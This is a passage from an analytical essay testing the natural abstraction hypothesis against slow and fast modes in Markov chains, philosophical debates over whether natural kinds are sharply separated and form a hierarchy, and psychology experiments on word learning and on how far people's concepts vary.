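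*Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) addresses the complaint that the best palette depends on the measure of error. It replaces the usual measure of information with two alternatives, Rényi and Jeffreys information. The best summary changes, but the critical values of β, at which new quantities appear in the summary, do not. Wentworth would expect this. However, the result covers only variables that follow bell curves, and the best summary still depends on the choice of Y. Someone who wants the words and someone who wants to identify the speaker can get quite different summaries from the same recording, and both count as correct under this method.

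### Slow and fast changes

The information bottleneck defines relevance by a chosen variable Y, but relevance can also be defined by how long information lasts. Whatever an observer's interests, they can only use information later if it lasts long enough. The telephone theorem covers information that lasts forever, but information in a Markov chain can also fade slowly.

In many Markov chains, the influence of the starting state is a sum of patterns, called modes, and each mode shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. This factor is the mode's eigenvalue. The bit that each player flips with probability 0.1 has one such mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.8. After twenty steps only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the original correlation is left. (Every chain also has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 for its long-run average, which by itself tells you nothing about the start.)

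Suppose a chain has three modes with eigenvalues of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.3. After 50 steps, 95% of the first mode is left, 90% of the second, and practically none of the third. Anyone will then count two conserved quantities, whether they require half of a quantity to be left or only a thousandth. The count also stays at two for a long time, because the fast mode falls below 1% within four steps and both slow modes stay above 50% for about 350.

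Another chain has eigenvalues of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. After 50 steps, the corresponding modes have shrunk to 0.61, 0.08 and 0.005 of their original size. The number of conserved quantities is one if at least half of a mode must remain for it to count, two if a twentieth must remain, and three if a thousandth must. Waiting longer doesn't settle the number, because by the time one mode has clearly gone, the next has already shrunk a lot.

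| Eigenvalues | Left after 50 steps | Conserved if half must be left | If a twentieth | If a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.998, 0.3 | 0.95, 0.90, almost 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.61, 0.08, 0.005 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A gap between slow and fast modes therefore gives a definite number of conserved quantities even over a finite time, but it does not fully determine what they are. In the chain with two slow modes, any mixture of the two also survives 50 steps almost intact, like the mixtures of speed and temperature. Each slow mode keeps its form as it fades, while the proportions of a mixture gradually change. But with eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.998, the proportions change by only about 5% in 50 steps, so an observer would need to wait much longer, or measure very accurately, to tell the modes from their mixtures.

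Gaps of this kind can also turn a continuous quantity into categories. The lever of a light switch can point in any direction between its two ends, but if you let go of it partway, it moves to one end in a fraction of a second and may then stay there for hours. The only lasting information is which end the lever is at, so "on" and "off" are separate concepts even though the lever moves continuously. A dimmer knob stays wherever you leave it. Its position is a good summary of the lamp's state, but every setting lasts equally well, so nothing in the knob divides "bright" from "dim".

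### Levels of description

Jenner and colleagues asked whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or whether one can pass smoothly from one to the next. The answer depends on the system, and it is mixed even for a gas. A molecule of air collides with another after much less than a billionth of a second. If a sealed, insulated box of air 10 centimetres long is warmer at one end than the other, and the air does not stir, the difference takes about 48 seconds to fall to 37% of its initial size. This enormous gap is why temperature is a very good concept and the velocity of a particular molecule is a very poor one.

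There is no comparable gap between temperature patterns of different sizes. A pattern that alternates twice as often along the box fades four times as fast, in about 12 seconds, and one that alternates three times as often fades in about 5. Finer patterns continue the series without a break. How many of them belong in a description of the gas depends on how far ahead you want to predict. After several minutes, only the total energy matters. The molecules and the exactly conserved total energy are therefore sharply separate levels, but the temperature patterns between them are not sharply separated from one another.

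This supports the worry about finite distances that Wentworth accepted in 2023. Everyday objects belong to the middle range, since they last much longer than molecular collisions but not forever. Wentworth and Lorell likewise expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate. For approximate concepts to be separate, other candidates must do much worse at the distances and times that matter to an observer, and no theorem guarantees that they do.

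Some systems change abruptly from one set of summaries to another. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a standard model of a magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant parts of the grid are independent, so they share no information to summarize. Once it is strong enough, most of the magnets point the same way, and that shared direction becomes a natural latent between distant parts. They describe freezing similarly. Distant chunks of a gas share quantities such as temperature and pressure, but once the substance becomes a rigid solid, you can also infer the position and orientation of the whole from any piece.

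These changes are evidence that a smooth cause can produce a sharp difference between concepts. But at the transition in the magnet, aligned magnets form patches of every size, so no scale stands out. A reader of the essay on natural latents suggested that the usual abstractions break down at such points. If so, the clearest boundaries between concepts can include conditions that have no clear levels.

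### What the world would have to be like

Two concepts can be separate in practice even when a continuous range of possible states connects them, as with liquid water and steam. At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100°C and its density falls abruptly by a factor of about 1,600, which makes the two easy to tell apart. But above about 374°C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, there is no difference between liquid and gas. Heating water under high pressure, then lowering the pressure and cooling it, can therefore turn liquid into steam through a continuous series of intermediate states, without boiling. People have separate concepts for liquid water and steam because they rarely encounter these intermediate states.

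An unbroken chain of ancestors links every dog to every cat, and each animal in the chain was much like its parents. Dogs and cats form separate clusters because the animals in between are dead. If we included every animal that has ever lived, the clusters would join.

For natural concepts to be discrete in Wentworth's sense, intermediate cases can exist but must be rare in the part of the world that the minds in question observe. The gaps between clusters must also be wide compared with the differences between those minds, so that a change of units, error measure or sample shifts the edges of a cluster without moving points from one cluster to another. Different properties must produce roughly the same clusters, as a dog's bark and genome do. For quantities rather than categories, there must be a gap between the quantities that last and those that fade over the periods the minds care about.

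We can expect these conditions to hold in many places for physical reasons. Systems with a few stable states, such as the light switch, spend little time between them, and living things reproduce by copying, so many of their properties keep occurring together. But hills vary continuously in height and steepness, and a river has no definite point at which it becomes an estuary. The claim that natural concepts are discrete is therefore much more plausible for some subjects than for others.

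The gaps between clusters can also close. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters because manufacturers build few vehicles in between. If manufacturers built enough intermediate designs, the clusters would change. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this would require a change in which vehicles exist, not just a different way of looking at the same ones. That is a fair defence against the charge that concepts are arbitrary, but it also means that the set of natural concepts can change when the world does.

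## Whether natural categories may cut across one another

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether there are gaps between natural kinds, the categories that exist in nature and not just by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as a clear example of a natural kind. A group made up of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar is arbitrary. Culinary vegetables fall in between, because cooks have good reasons to group them, but those reasons have more to do with cooking than with plants.

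The article lists six features that philosophers often require of natural kinds. Members should share natural properties, we should be able to generalise from some members to others, the kinds should figure in laws of nature, and the members should form a kind, which things with a mass of 1 kilogram do not. The other two features bear on the claim that natural concepts are discrete and non-overlapping. Kinds should be categorically distinct, so that no kind passes smoothly into another, and they should form a hierarchy, so that if two different kinds share any members, one contains the other. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, also treats sharpness and hierarchy as separate assumptions, and a set of categories can satisfy either one without the other.

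### Categories with no smooth passage between them

Brian Ellis, who holds that natural kinds have essences, argues that they must also be categorically distinct. If one kind shaded smoothly into another, he argues, people would have to draw the border between them, so the kinds would not be natural. The chemical elements meet this requirement. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom has a number in between. Biological species do not meet it because they evolve gradually, and Ellis counts this as a reason to deny that they are natural kinds. John Locke reasoned similarly in the seventeenth century. He expected genuine species to have gaps between them, saw only gradual differences, and concluded that the species people name are conventional.

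Wentworth's claim is less demanding than Ellis's because it rules out intermediate concepts rather than intermediate things. Dogs and cats fail Ellis's test because a chain of ancestors links them, but they can still pass Wentworth's because the animals in between are dead. Ellis's argument does not allow for two groups separated by a wide gap with no exact boundary in it.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds fits such cases better. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism makes departures from the cluster unlikely to last. The mechanism may be internal, such as the way an organism develops, or external, such as a habitat where animals with the wrong camouflage are less likely to survive. For example, some worms that live at hot vents on the ocean floor have no gut and depend on bacteria inside them for food. A worm that lost a property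 the bacteria need would die, so the properties stay together.

On Boyd's view, no single property has to be present in every member of a kind, and borderline cases can exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says the view rejects categorical distinctness, though it leaves open whether kinds form a hierarchy. But the mechanisms Boyd describes also explain why borderline cases are often rare, which Wentworth needs.

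Boyd's account faces the problem of deciding what counts as a single mechanism. Carl Craver, a philosopher of science, argues that convention partly determines where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Matthew Slater avoids the problem by asking only whether the cluster is stable enough to support predictions, whatever keeps it stable. This brings the account closer to the idea of a natural latent, which is defined by what you can infer, not by what causes it.

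A stable cluster need not be a natural latent. Boyd allows some properties in a cluster to favour others directly, so they may remain related even once you know the kind. For example, extreme height in humans often comes with serious disorders. Height is therefore still relevant to health once you know that someone is human, so "human" alone does not fully mediate between the two.

### The hierarchy thesis

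The Linnaean system in biology is the usual model of a hierarchy. No organism belongs to two species, and a genus that contains some members of a species contains them all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the isotopes of hydrogen as another example. Protium, deuterium and tritium atoms all have one proton, but zero, one and two neutrons respectively. Each isotope is a sub-kind of hydrogen, and no atom belongs to two of them.

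The philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn held a version of the thesis called the no-overlap principle, according to which two kinds may share members only if one is a sub-kind of the other. He reasoned that knowing a kind means having expectations about its members, so we would have conflicting expectations about a thing that belonged to two unrelated kinds. If an animal were both a dog and a cat, for example, we would expect it both to bark and to miaow.

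This is a good reason to keep dogs and cats apart, but it applies only when two kinds lead us to make competing predictions about the same matter. We expect a flea to have six legs because it is an insect, and to feed on a host because it is a parasite. Both expectations are correct. Neither kind contains the other, yet a flea belongs to both without the conflict that Kuhn's principle is meant to prevent.

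*Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (Khalidi, 1998) uses the flea as an example of an animal that belongs to two crosscutting categories. Fleas are both parasites and insects, but tapeworms are parasites that are not insects, and flies are insects that are not parasites. Khalidi finds the same pattern throughout science. Solids, liquids and gases cut across the chemical elements, acids and bases cut across organic and inorganic compounds, and larvae, pupae and adults cut across insect species.

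The philosopher Ian Hacking had tried to defend the hierarchy against such cases. He accepted that "poison" is a scientific category that includes both plants and minerals, but denied that it is a "real kind". A real kind, a notion he took from John Stuart Mill, always has properties left to discover beyond those used to define it. Hacking thought that arsenic qualifies, but that poisons have little in common except that they can kill people who swallow them.

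Khalidi replies that this does not work for parasites. Biologists have discovered facts about parasites that are not part of the definition. For example, particular triggers start a parasite's change from its infective stage to its parasitic stage, and other triggers start each later change in its development. If a kind is real when investigating it leads to discoveries, then "parasite" is a real kind, even though it cuts across "insect".

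Crosscutting categories can coexist because they serve different interests. Biologists who use the Linnaean system mainly want to trace descent through time, while parasitologists want to know how organisms live together now. Khalidi contrasts this with classical and relativistic mechanics, which served roughly the same aims and were therefore rivals. He adds that a category must still help to predict and explain things, whatever interest it serves. This is close to Wentworth's view that people's values determine which concepts they use from those the world makes available, though Khalidi does not claim that only a few are available.

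A defender could adopt the weaker thesis that categories form a hierarchy within each theory. Khalidi finds this more plausible but points out that the defender could then explain away any two cross-cutting categories by assigning them to different theories. The thesis therefore needs an independent way to tell one theory from another.

In a 2010 chapter discussing the hierarchy thesis, Emma Tobin took a case from biochemistry, where it is harder to separate the categories in this way. Most enzymes are proteins, but some are made of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Many proteins are not enzymes, such as the collagen that gives skin and tendons their strength. So "enzyme" and "protein" cross-cut, although the same biochemists use both. *Macromolecular Pluralism* supports a similar conclusion about kinds of protein. It argues that biochemists often distinguish proteins by function instead of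 structure, and that this leads to more than one legitimate classification. Some crystallins, for instance, help form the lens of the eye and also work as enzymes.

John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" holds that there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds, and that these divisions are real. For example, gardeners call both tiger lilies and calla lilies "lilies", while botanists long put tiger lilies in the same family as onions and calla lilies in a different one. Dupré thinks that both groupings can reflect real features of the plants, and that neither is the only correct one.

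The lily example may not persuade anyone who believes in a hierarchy, since gardeners are not trying to find natural kinds and botanists have since moved onions to another family. Dupré also argues from species, which biologists define in several ways. One definition groups organisms that can interbreed and another groups them by common descent, so asexual organisms can form a species only under the second. A defender of the hierarchy can reply that biologists have yet to find the right definition, so a clearer test would use things that scientists already agree how to define and count.

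### One set of proteins sorted three ways

Havstad (2020), in *Complexity Begets Crosscutting, Dooms Hierarchy*, provides such a test using nuclear receptors, proteins that bind to DNA in the nucleus of a cell and change which genes are active. Hormones, vitamins and similar molecules switch many of them on. Humans have 48. Biologists agree on what a nuclear receptor is and which proteins qualify. They also agree that they need several ways to classify these proteins, and researchers in the same laboratories use these classifications side by side.

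The first arrangement groups receptors by mechanism, based on what kind of molecule activates them and whether they need a partner. Receptors for steroid hormones such as oestrogen work in pairs of identical molecules. Others pair with a different protein, often the retinoid X receptor (RXR), which is also on the list, and some work alone.

The second arrangement groups the receptors by ancestry. Biologists compare their genetic sequences and infer a family tree from the similarities. This method has produced several fairly settled families, including one of receptors similar to the thyroid hormone receptor and another of those similar to a receptor called nerve growth factor IB.

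The third classifies receptors by effect. Researchers measured how active the gene for each of 49 receptors is in 39 types of cell, mainly to learn which bodily processes each receptor influences. They found two broad groups, each containing three smaller clusters. One group is involved in reproduction, development and growth, and the other in nutrition, metabolism and excretion. One receptor was left over because it is active in only one type of cell.

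Three receptors show that the first two arrangements cross-cut. The thyroid hormone receptor belongs to the thyroid-like family and pairs with RXR. RORα belongs to the same family but usually works alone. Nurr1 belongs to the nerve growth factor IB-like family but can pair with RXR. So the thyroid-like family and the group of receptors that can pair with RXR overlap, but neither contains the other.

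This breaks the hierarchy requirement but not categorical distinctness, since the example contains no series of intermediate proteins between RORα and Nurr1. Havstad chose a technical category and a single field of research so that a defender could not easily blame the overlap on different disciplines or loose everyday words. In her view, people's interests explain why they sort the receptors in a given way, but the groups exist because the receptors are complex, with several parts, functions and evolutionary histories.

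A defender could still say that only the lowest-level categories are natural. There would then be 48 natural kinds of human nuclear receptor, and every larger grouping would be merely convenient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this option for monists, who believe in one correct classification. It has a serious drawback, because membership of the larger groups supports many of the predictions that make the categories useful. For example, a biologist who finds a new receptor can infer a good deal about its sequence from its family, and about how it works from its partner.

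Havstad argues against the view that there is only one natural classification and that its categories are nested. The first claim could be true without the second. A single fixed set of categories, the same for everyone, could include the thyroid-like family, the partners of RXR and the receptors that regulate metabolism without forming a hierarchy.

Wentworth needs only this kind of uniqueness, and so does Franklin-Hall (2015). Her *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* proposes perhaps the closest idea in philosophy to a natural abstraction. It identifies natural kinds with categories that would serve many inquirers well, including some with aims and abilities quite unlike ours. Havstad treats this proposal as a sign that philosophers still hope for one true taxonomy. But inquirers could converge on one set of categories that includes overlapping ones, such as "insect" and "parasite".

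### From members to information

The debate about kinds is about which things belong to a category, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about what information a summary keeps. To compare them, we can treat each category as a yes-or-no question about a randomly chosen thing, then measure how much knowing one answer reduces our uncertainty about another.

Suppose there are 100 species, of which 50 are insects and 50 are parasites, with 25 in both groups. If you learn that a species is an insect, the chance that it is a parasite is still one half. The two categories cross-cut but share no information. Now suppose ten of the insects are fleas. "Flea" is nested inside "insect", and learning whether a species is a flea gives you about 0.11 bits of information about whether it is an insect.

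Two categories can be independent only if they cross-cut, as long as each includes some of the things under discussion and excludes others. If one category contains the other, or if they have no members in common, knowing whether something belongs to one always changes the odds that it belongs to the other. "Non-overlapping" could mean that two categories share no information or that they do not cross-cut, but no pair can meet both conditions. Anyone who says that natural concepts do not overlap has to say which they mean, unless they mean only that the concepts do not blend.

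Categories can cross-cut and still have sharp borders. Sorting nuclei by number of protons gives a neat hierarchy, with the isotopes of hydrogen grouped under hydrogen, but we can also sort nuclei by number of neutrons. The categories "hydrogen" and "one neutron" cross-cut, because deuterium belongs to both, protium only to the first and helium-3 only to the second. Both categories have sharp borders because protons and neutrons come in whole numbers.

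The number of neutrons in a nucleus is useful to physicists in its own right, though a philosopher might object that "one neutron" is a shared property and not a kind. Nuclei with 50 neutrons tend to be especially stable, whichever element they belong to, while an atom's chemical behaviour depends almost entirely on its number of protons. A mind therefore has a reason to track the two numbers separately, as it does with a gear's speed and temperature.

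Conversely, species satisfy the hierarchy requirement because they fit inside genera, but they fail the discreteness requirement because they change gradually over evolutionary time. Liquids and gases fail both requirements, since they cut across the elements and one can change smoothly into the other, as water and steam do under high pressure.

| Categories | No smooth passage | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
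| Hydrogen and its isotopes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Nuclei sorted by protons and by neutrons | Satisfied | Broken |
| Species and genera over evolutionary time | Broken | Satisfied |
| Elements, liquids and gases | Broken | Broken |

Natural latents can cross-cut in the same way. Suppose one bit records a fact that all insects share, and a second, independent bit records a fact that all parasites share. A fly carries the first bit, a tapeworm carries the second and a flea carries both. The natural latent over the fly and the flea is only the first bit, and the one over the flea and the tapeworm is only the second. Both latents satisfy the conditions exactly, yet they share no information and no series of intermediate latents joins them. Condensation can represent the example equally well, because its sets of observables may also cross-cut.

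Cross-cutting can even keep a set of concepts small. Ten yes-or-no distinctions that combine freely can tell apart 1,024 sorts of thing, while a hierarchy of two-way splits needs 1,023 splits to separate the same sorts. If a hierarchy first divides organisms into groups such as insects, worms and plants, the distinction between parasites and other organisms must be repeated within each group, which leaves no single place to store what all parasites have in common.

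Dupré's argument counts more against the claim that natural concepts are few. If there are countless legitimate classifications, there may be a huge number of natural concepts, even if there are clear gaps between them. But the examples show only that biologists need several classifications of the same organisms or proteins. They also concern humans, who might share a few useful classifications that other minds would not use.

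Jenner and colleagues likened natural abstractions to natural kinds, but noted that artefacts can be natural abstractions, whereas philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds. Cars, like trees, are probably natural abstractions.

A hierarchy of natural abstractions is harder to defend if it includes cars. Hacking could exclude poisons because he wanted only real kinds, and stricter philosophers can exclude anything that depends on human purposes. But cars depend on human purposes, so someone who accepts them cannot exclude cross-cutting categories on that ground. Electric cars are also an example of cross-cutting, because they share steering and seats with petrol cars, and batteries and motors with electric boats.

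## What human concepts show

Wentworth's most frequent argument that natural concepts are few is based on how people learn ordinary words. A child who hears "dog" a few times can usually apply it to dogs she has never seen. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that many other meanings also fit what she has heard. If someone says "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past, the word could mean any mammal, anything with spots, the front half of a dog, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Wentworth and Lorell infer that people must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word.

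### How much an example can tell a learner

Suppose objects differ only in twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether they have fur or wheels. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of object. A category can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible categories. If a learner points at an object and asks whether a word applies to it, the answer provides at most one bit of information. A learner who thought every category equally likely would need about a million answers, one for each kind of object. With only 10,000 candidate categories, the learner would need about 13 bits, which 14 well-chosen questions could provide.

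Children often need far fewer than 14 examples. One reason is that an example can provide more than one bit if the speaker picks it to illustrate the word. When a parent chooses one of a million kinds of object to point at, the choice can provide up to 20 bits. Three such examples provide at most 60 bits, enough to single out one of about 10¹⁸ equally likely candidates. But singling out one of all possible categories takes about a million bits. A learner who succeeds with three examples must therefore have started with more than 99.99% of the necessary information, as Wentworth and Lorell's argument requires.

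This shows that the likely meanings of a word are few compared with all conceivable categories, but not that they are few enough to list, since 10¹⁸ is far too many.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates are equally likely. If they are not, there can be infinitely many. Suppose the first candidate has a probability of one half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on forever. Identifying the right one then takes only 2 bits on average. Quick learning therefore requires a concentrated prior, meaning that the learner's initial beliefs strongly favour a small number of meanings, though they need not rule out the rest.

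### Dalmatians, dogs and animals

Xu and Tenenbaum tested how people choose between meanings that all fit the examples. In their first experiment, 22 students helped Mr Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. The students saw photographs of one or three "feps", for instance, and then looked for other feps among 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles, including two Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. Each set of three examples showed three Dalmatians, three different dogs (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mongrel), or three different animals (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). Similar sets of peppers and trucks tested the same three levels of generality among vegetables and vehicles.

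Xu and Tenenbaum also ran two experiments with children aged three and four. In the better controlled one, the experimenter held up toys and asked 36 children whether each was a fep, and they answered yes or no. When there was only one example of a fep, the experimenter named it three times, and when there were three, the experimenter named each once, so every child heard the word equally often. The table shows the share of matching objects that people accepted, using dogs to represent all three groups of objects.

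| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

People were much less willing to call other dogs feps after seeing three Dalmatians called feps than after seeing only one. The two extra Dalmatians don't rule out "dog" or "animal" as the meaning, because they are dogs and animals too. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the change as a response to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", three feps picked at random would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

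Their model turns this into a rule that favours the smallest category that fits. If the examples are a random sample of a category, the probability of getting exactly these n examples is

P(examples | category) = (1 / size)ⁿ

and it is zero if the category excludes any of them. The learner multiplies this by the category's prior probability and compares the results.

For example, if three nested categories have 10, 100 and 1,000 members and equal prior probabilities, one example that belongs to all three gives the smallest a probability of 90%. Three such examples raise it to 99.9%.

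Adults do not start with equal probabilities, since most of them extended "fep" to other dogs after seeing a single Dalmatian. When Xu and Tenenbaum made "dog", "pepper" and "truck" ten times as likely in advance, their model's correlation with the adults' choices rose from 0.89 to 0.99. If we give the middle category in the numerical example the same advantage, it ties with the smallest after one example, at just under 50% each. After three examples, the smallest still has 99%.

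The extra weight did not improve the match with the children's choices. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned to favour this level from how people usually name things. If so, the prior reflects habits of speech as well as the structure of the world.

### Whether the result holds up

In *Learning words in space and time*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) offered another explanation, that seeing several similar objects together draws attention to what they share. When the team showed the examples one at a time, people who had seen three Dalmatians became more willing to apply the word to other dogs, the opposite of what Xu and Tenenbaum had found.

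Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, reproduced both results in 12 experiments with 50 online participants each. The order of the trials explained the disagreement: the original effect was large when people saw the single examples first, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence, but it disappeared or reversed when they saw the sets of three first. Lewis and Frank think that people who saw the sets first remembered those examples and did not treat the later one as a single example. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, also found the original effect with both kinds of presentation.

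How broadly children extend a word also depends on who chooses the examples. In a companion study, Xu and Tenenbaum let some children choose the second and third examples themselves and offered a sticker for getting both right, so the children chose objects very like the first. They then extended the word more broadly than children whose teacher had picked similar examples. This makes sense because a teacher's choices are evidence about the word's meaning, whereas a child who chooses an object learns only that the word applies to it. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, replicated this result in five experiments, with a smaller effect.

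Psychologists still disagree about whether children reason as the model describes. *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2014) challenges the model. But Wentworth's argument depends mainly on how few examples people need, so it could hold even if the model is wrong about how people use those examples.

### Where the starting beliefs come from

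Xu and Tenenbaum explain why useful learning requires a prior that puts most of its weight on "a relatively small number of hypotheses". If all sets of objects were equally likely meanings, the rule about size would always favour the set that contained only the examples, and the learner would never apply a word to anything new.

To find out which categories people favour, Xu and Tenenbaum asked the students to rate how similar pairs of the objects were. They then grouped the objects by computer into a tree of nested clusters, and treated nearly every cluster as a possible meaning. Clusters that were very different from the objects around them got a higher prior probability. For instance, the cluster of all the dogs got almost six times the weight of a cluster of dogs with a lot of white.

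This resembles Wentworth's picture of concepts as clusters with gaps around them, but the gaps varied in width. The cluster of trucks was barely distinct from a slightly larger one that also included a yellow school bus. A learner can handle such a small difference by giving the two clusters different weights, but it makes a definite list of the available concepts harder to draw up.

We also cannot tell from the ratings whether the world alone produced the clusters, because the students already knew the word "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that a child could build a similar tree by grouping the objects she has seen. Two children in similar surroundings would then arrive at similar candidates before anyone taught them the words. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts roughly this, but shared biology or a shared language could also give people similar priors.

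Very young children are a poor example of quick word learning. Wentworth and Lorell write that babies learn words from a handful of examples, but Xu and Tenenbaum report that many researchers describe the earliest word learning as slow and laborious. Children between 12 and 18 months often need to hear a word many times to learn it, and sometimes seem to lose words they had learned. However, at least one study found quick learning at this age.

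Early learning may be slow for several reasons, including poor memory. Xu and Tenenbaum also suggest that these children may not yet have narrowed down the possible meanings enough. If so, experience, perhaps including experience of language, supplies some of the information that lets a four-year-old learn quickly. This is compatible with natural abstractions, which minds have to learn from their surroundings, but it makes it harder to tell how much the world contributes and how much other speakers do.

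### Learning without gaps

A learner can also quickly narrow down a continuous range of meanings. Suppose "fep" means a stick up to some maximum length, and sticks of every length below the maximum are equally common. Before seeing any feps, you think the maximum is as likely to be between 10 and 20 centimetres as between 20 and 40, and so on for every doubling. If you see one fep 10 centimetres long, the probability that a 20-centimetre stick is also a fep is one half. If you see three feps, the longest 10 centimetres, the probability falls to one eighth.

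The possible maximum lengths form a continuum, yet extra examples narrow the meaning for the same reason that three Dalmatians do. Close to the examples, however, the probability falls gradually. After three feps, an 11-centimetre stick still has about a 75% chance of being one, and the probability doesn't drop suddenly at any length. To distinguish a continuum of meanings from a discrete set, an experimenter would have to test people on many objects only slightly different from the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum's test photographs instead jumped from Dalmatians to a Labrador and a basset hound, and then to a cat, a bee, a seal and a bear.

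Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that children may attach words to broad or narrow regions of similar-looking things rather than to categories in a fixed tree. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for a concentrated prior than for gaps between concepts.

These results are not evidence against gaps between concepts either. Adults were unsure how far to extend "fep" after one example, but they may have been unsure whether it meant "Dalmatian" or "dog" without having blurred concepts of either. In the model, each candidate meaning has an exact membership, and the probability of extending the word drops gradually from Dalmatians to other animals because the model averages over the candidates.

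Colour words are a useful comparison because colours shade into one another. In a 1978 experiment that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett showed children a blue tray and an olive green one. An adult asked them to bring "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out from one or two such requests that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and roughly half remembered this about five weeks later. They could learn the word without knowing exactly where the colour ended.

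Languages also draw the boundaries between colours in different places. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, while English speakers usually call both "blue". This weakens the inference from quick learning to discreteness, since people quickly learn words whose boundaries depend partly on convention. Like the 100-colour palette, though, it is no objection to Wentworth's claim.

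### Words that apply to the same thing

The evidence that human concepts overlap is clearer. "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" can all apply to the same creature. Like the concepts of snow and its more specific kinds, they share information but remain distinct. Xu and Tenenbaum describe the learner's task as acquiring "a system of overlapping concepts" rather than dividing the world into categories with one word each.

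Some psychologists think that young children begin by assuming that each thing has only one name. The assumption would help a child who knows "dog" guess that a new word refers to something else. But she would have to give it up to learn "animal", "Dalmatian" or "pet".

Many ordinary categories cross-cut, like the scientific ones that philosophers discuss. In a furniture shop, both chairs and tables may be made of wood or metal, so a new word applied to a wooden chair could refer to the kind of object or to the material.

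In 2002, Sandeep Prasada, Krag Ferenz and Todd Haskell showed people objects made of unfamiliar materials and asked whether they would rather call one of them "a blicket", which suggests a kind of object, or "some blicket", which suggests a material. People tended to choose "a blicket" for a single object with a regular shape and "some blicket" for one with a complicated, irregular shape. When they saw several almost identical objects with the same irregular shape, they switched to "a blicket".

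Xu and Tenenbaum explain the switch with the rule that favours smaller categories. People can distinguish more shapes than materials, so each shape category is smaller. If "blicket" referred to a material, it would be a coincidence for every sample to have the same odd shape. In their view, people consider both categories and choose between them in the same way as between "Dalmatian" and "dog". Any account of natural concepts that forbids cross-cutting would therefore have to exclude many of the concepts people use every day.

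### How far people agree

Wentworth expects two people who are both familiar with snow to have the same concept of it. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looked for differences in how people think about ten common animals and ten American politicians.

Each of 1,799 people answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. A statistical method then sorted the people who had the same animal or politician into groups. It favored having few groups but also favored groups whose members answered alike, and it allowed for the inconsistency in each person's answers.

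Marti and colleagues studied up to about 100 people per word and found between 5 and 13 variants of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician concept. They then applied a method ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns exist in the wider population. Two people chosen at random shared a variant 14% to 70% of the time for animals, depending on the animal, and 13% to 33% of the time for politicians.

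These probabilities are more informative than the number of variants, because some variants may be rare. If two people match 70% of the time, at least 70% of people must share the most common variant. If they match only 14% of the time, at most about 37% of people can share any one variant. Some animal concepts are therefore much more widely shared than others.

The study also reports that two people's answers agreed 50% of the time on average, and from 33% to 62% of the time for individual words. The figures below 50% cannot be simple rates of agreement, because if a share p of people give one of two possible answers, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. The comparison of groups is therefore easier to interpret than these figures.

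A second experiment gave similar results with different questions. One thousand people answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a finch smart?", about 105 features of each animal or politician. This time there were 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of this disagreement may come from different ideas of what "graceful" means.

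### Different concepts or different beliefs

Marti and colleagues' results are evidence that people who use the same word don't always have the same concept in mind. They are less clear evidence against discrete concepts. If there are real gaps between the groups, each group could have a separate natural abstraction that shares a name with the others. For instance, botanists and cooks use "fruit" differently, and the US Supreme Court had to choose between the two meanings when it ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes.

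But the sorting method would divide people into groups even if their answers varied continuously, so it does not establish that there are gaps between the groups. Each group would be about as varied as one person's answers on two occasions. Marti and colleagues expect that more questions could reveal more variants. The evidence for discreteness would be stronger if the number of groups stayed the same as the questions became more detailed.

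A defender could also say that the study measured people's beliefs about finches, and that people may still share the concept of a finch. Two people could disagree about whether finches are smart yet pick out exactly the same birds. Wentworth makes the same point with the example of cells in wood.

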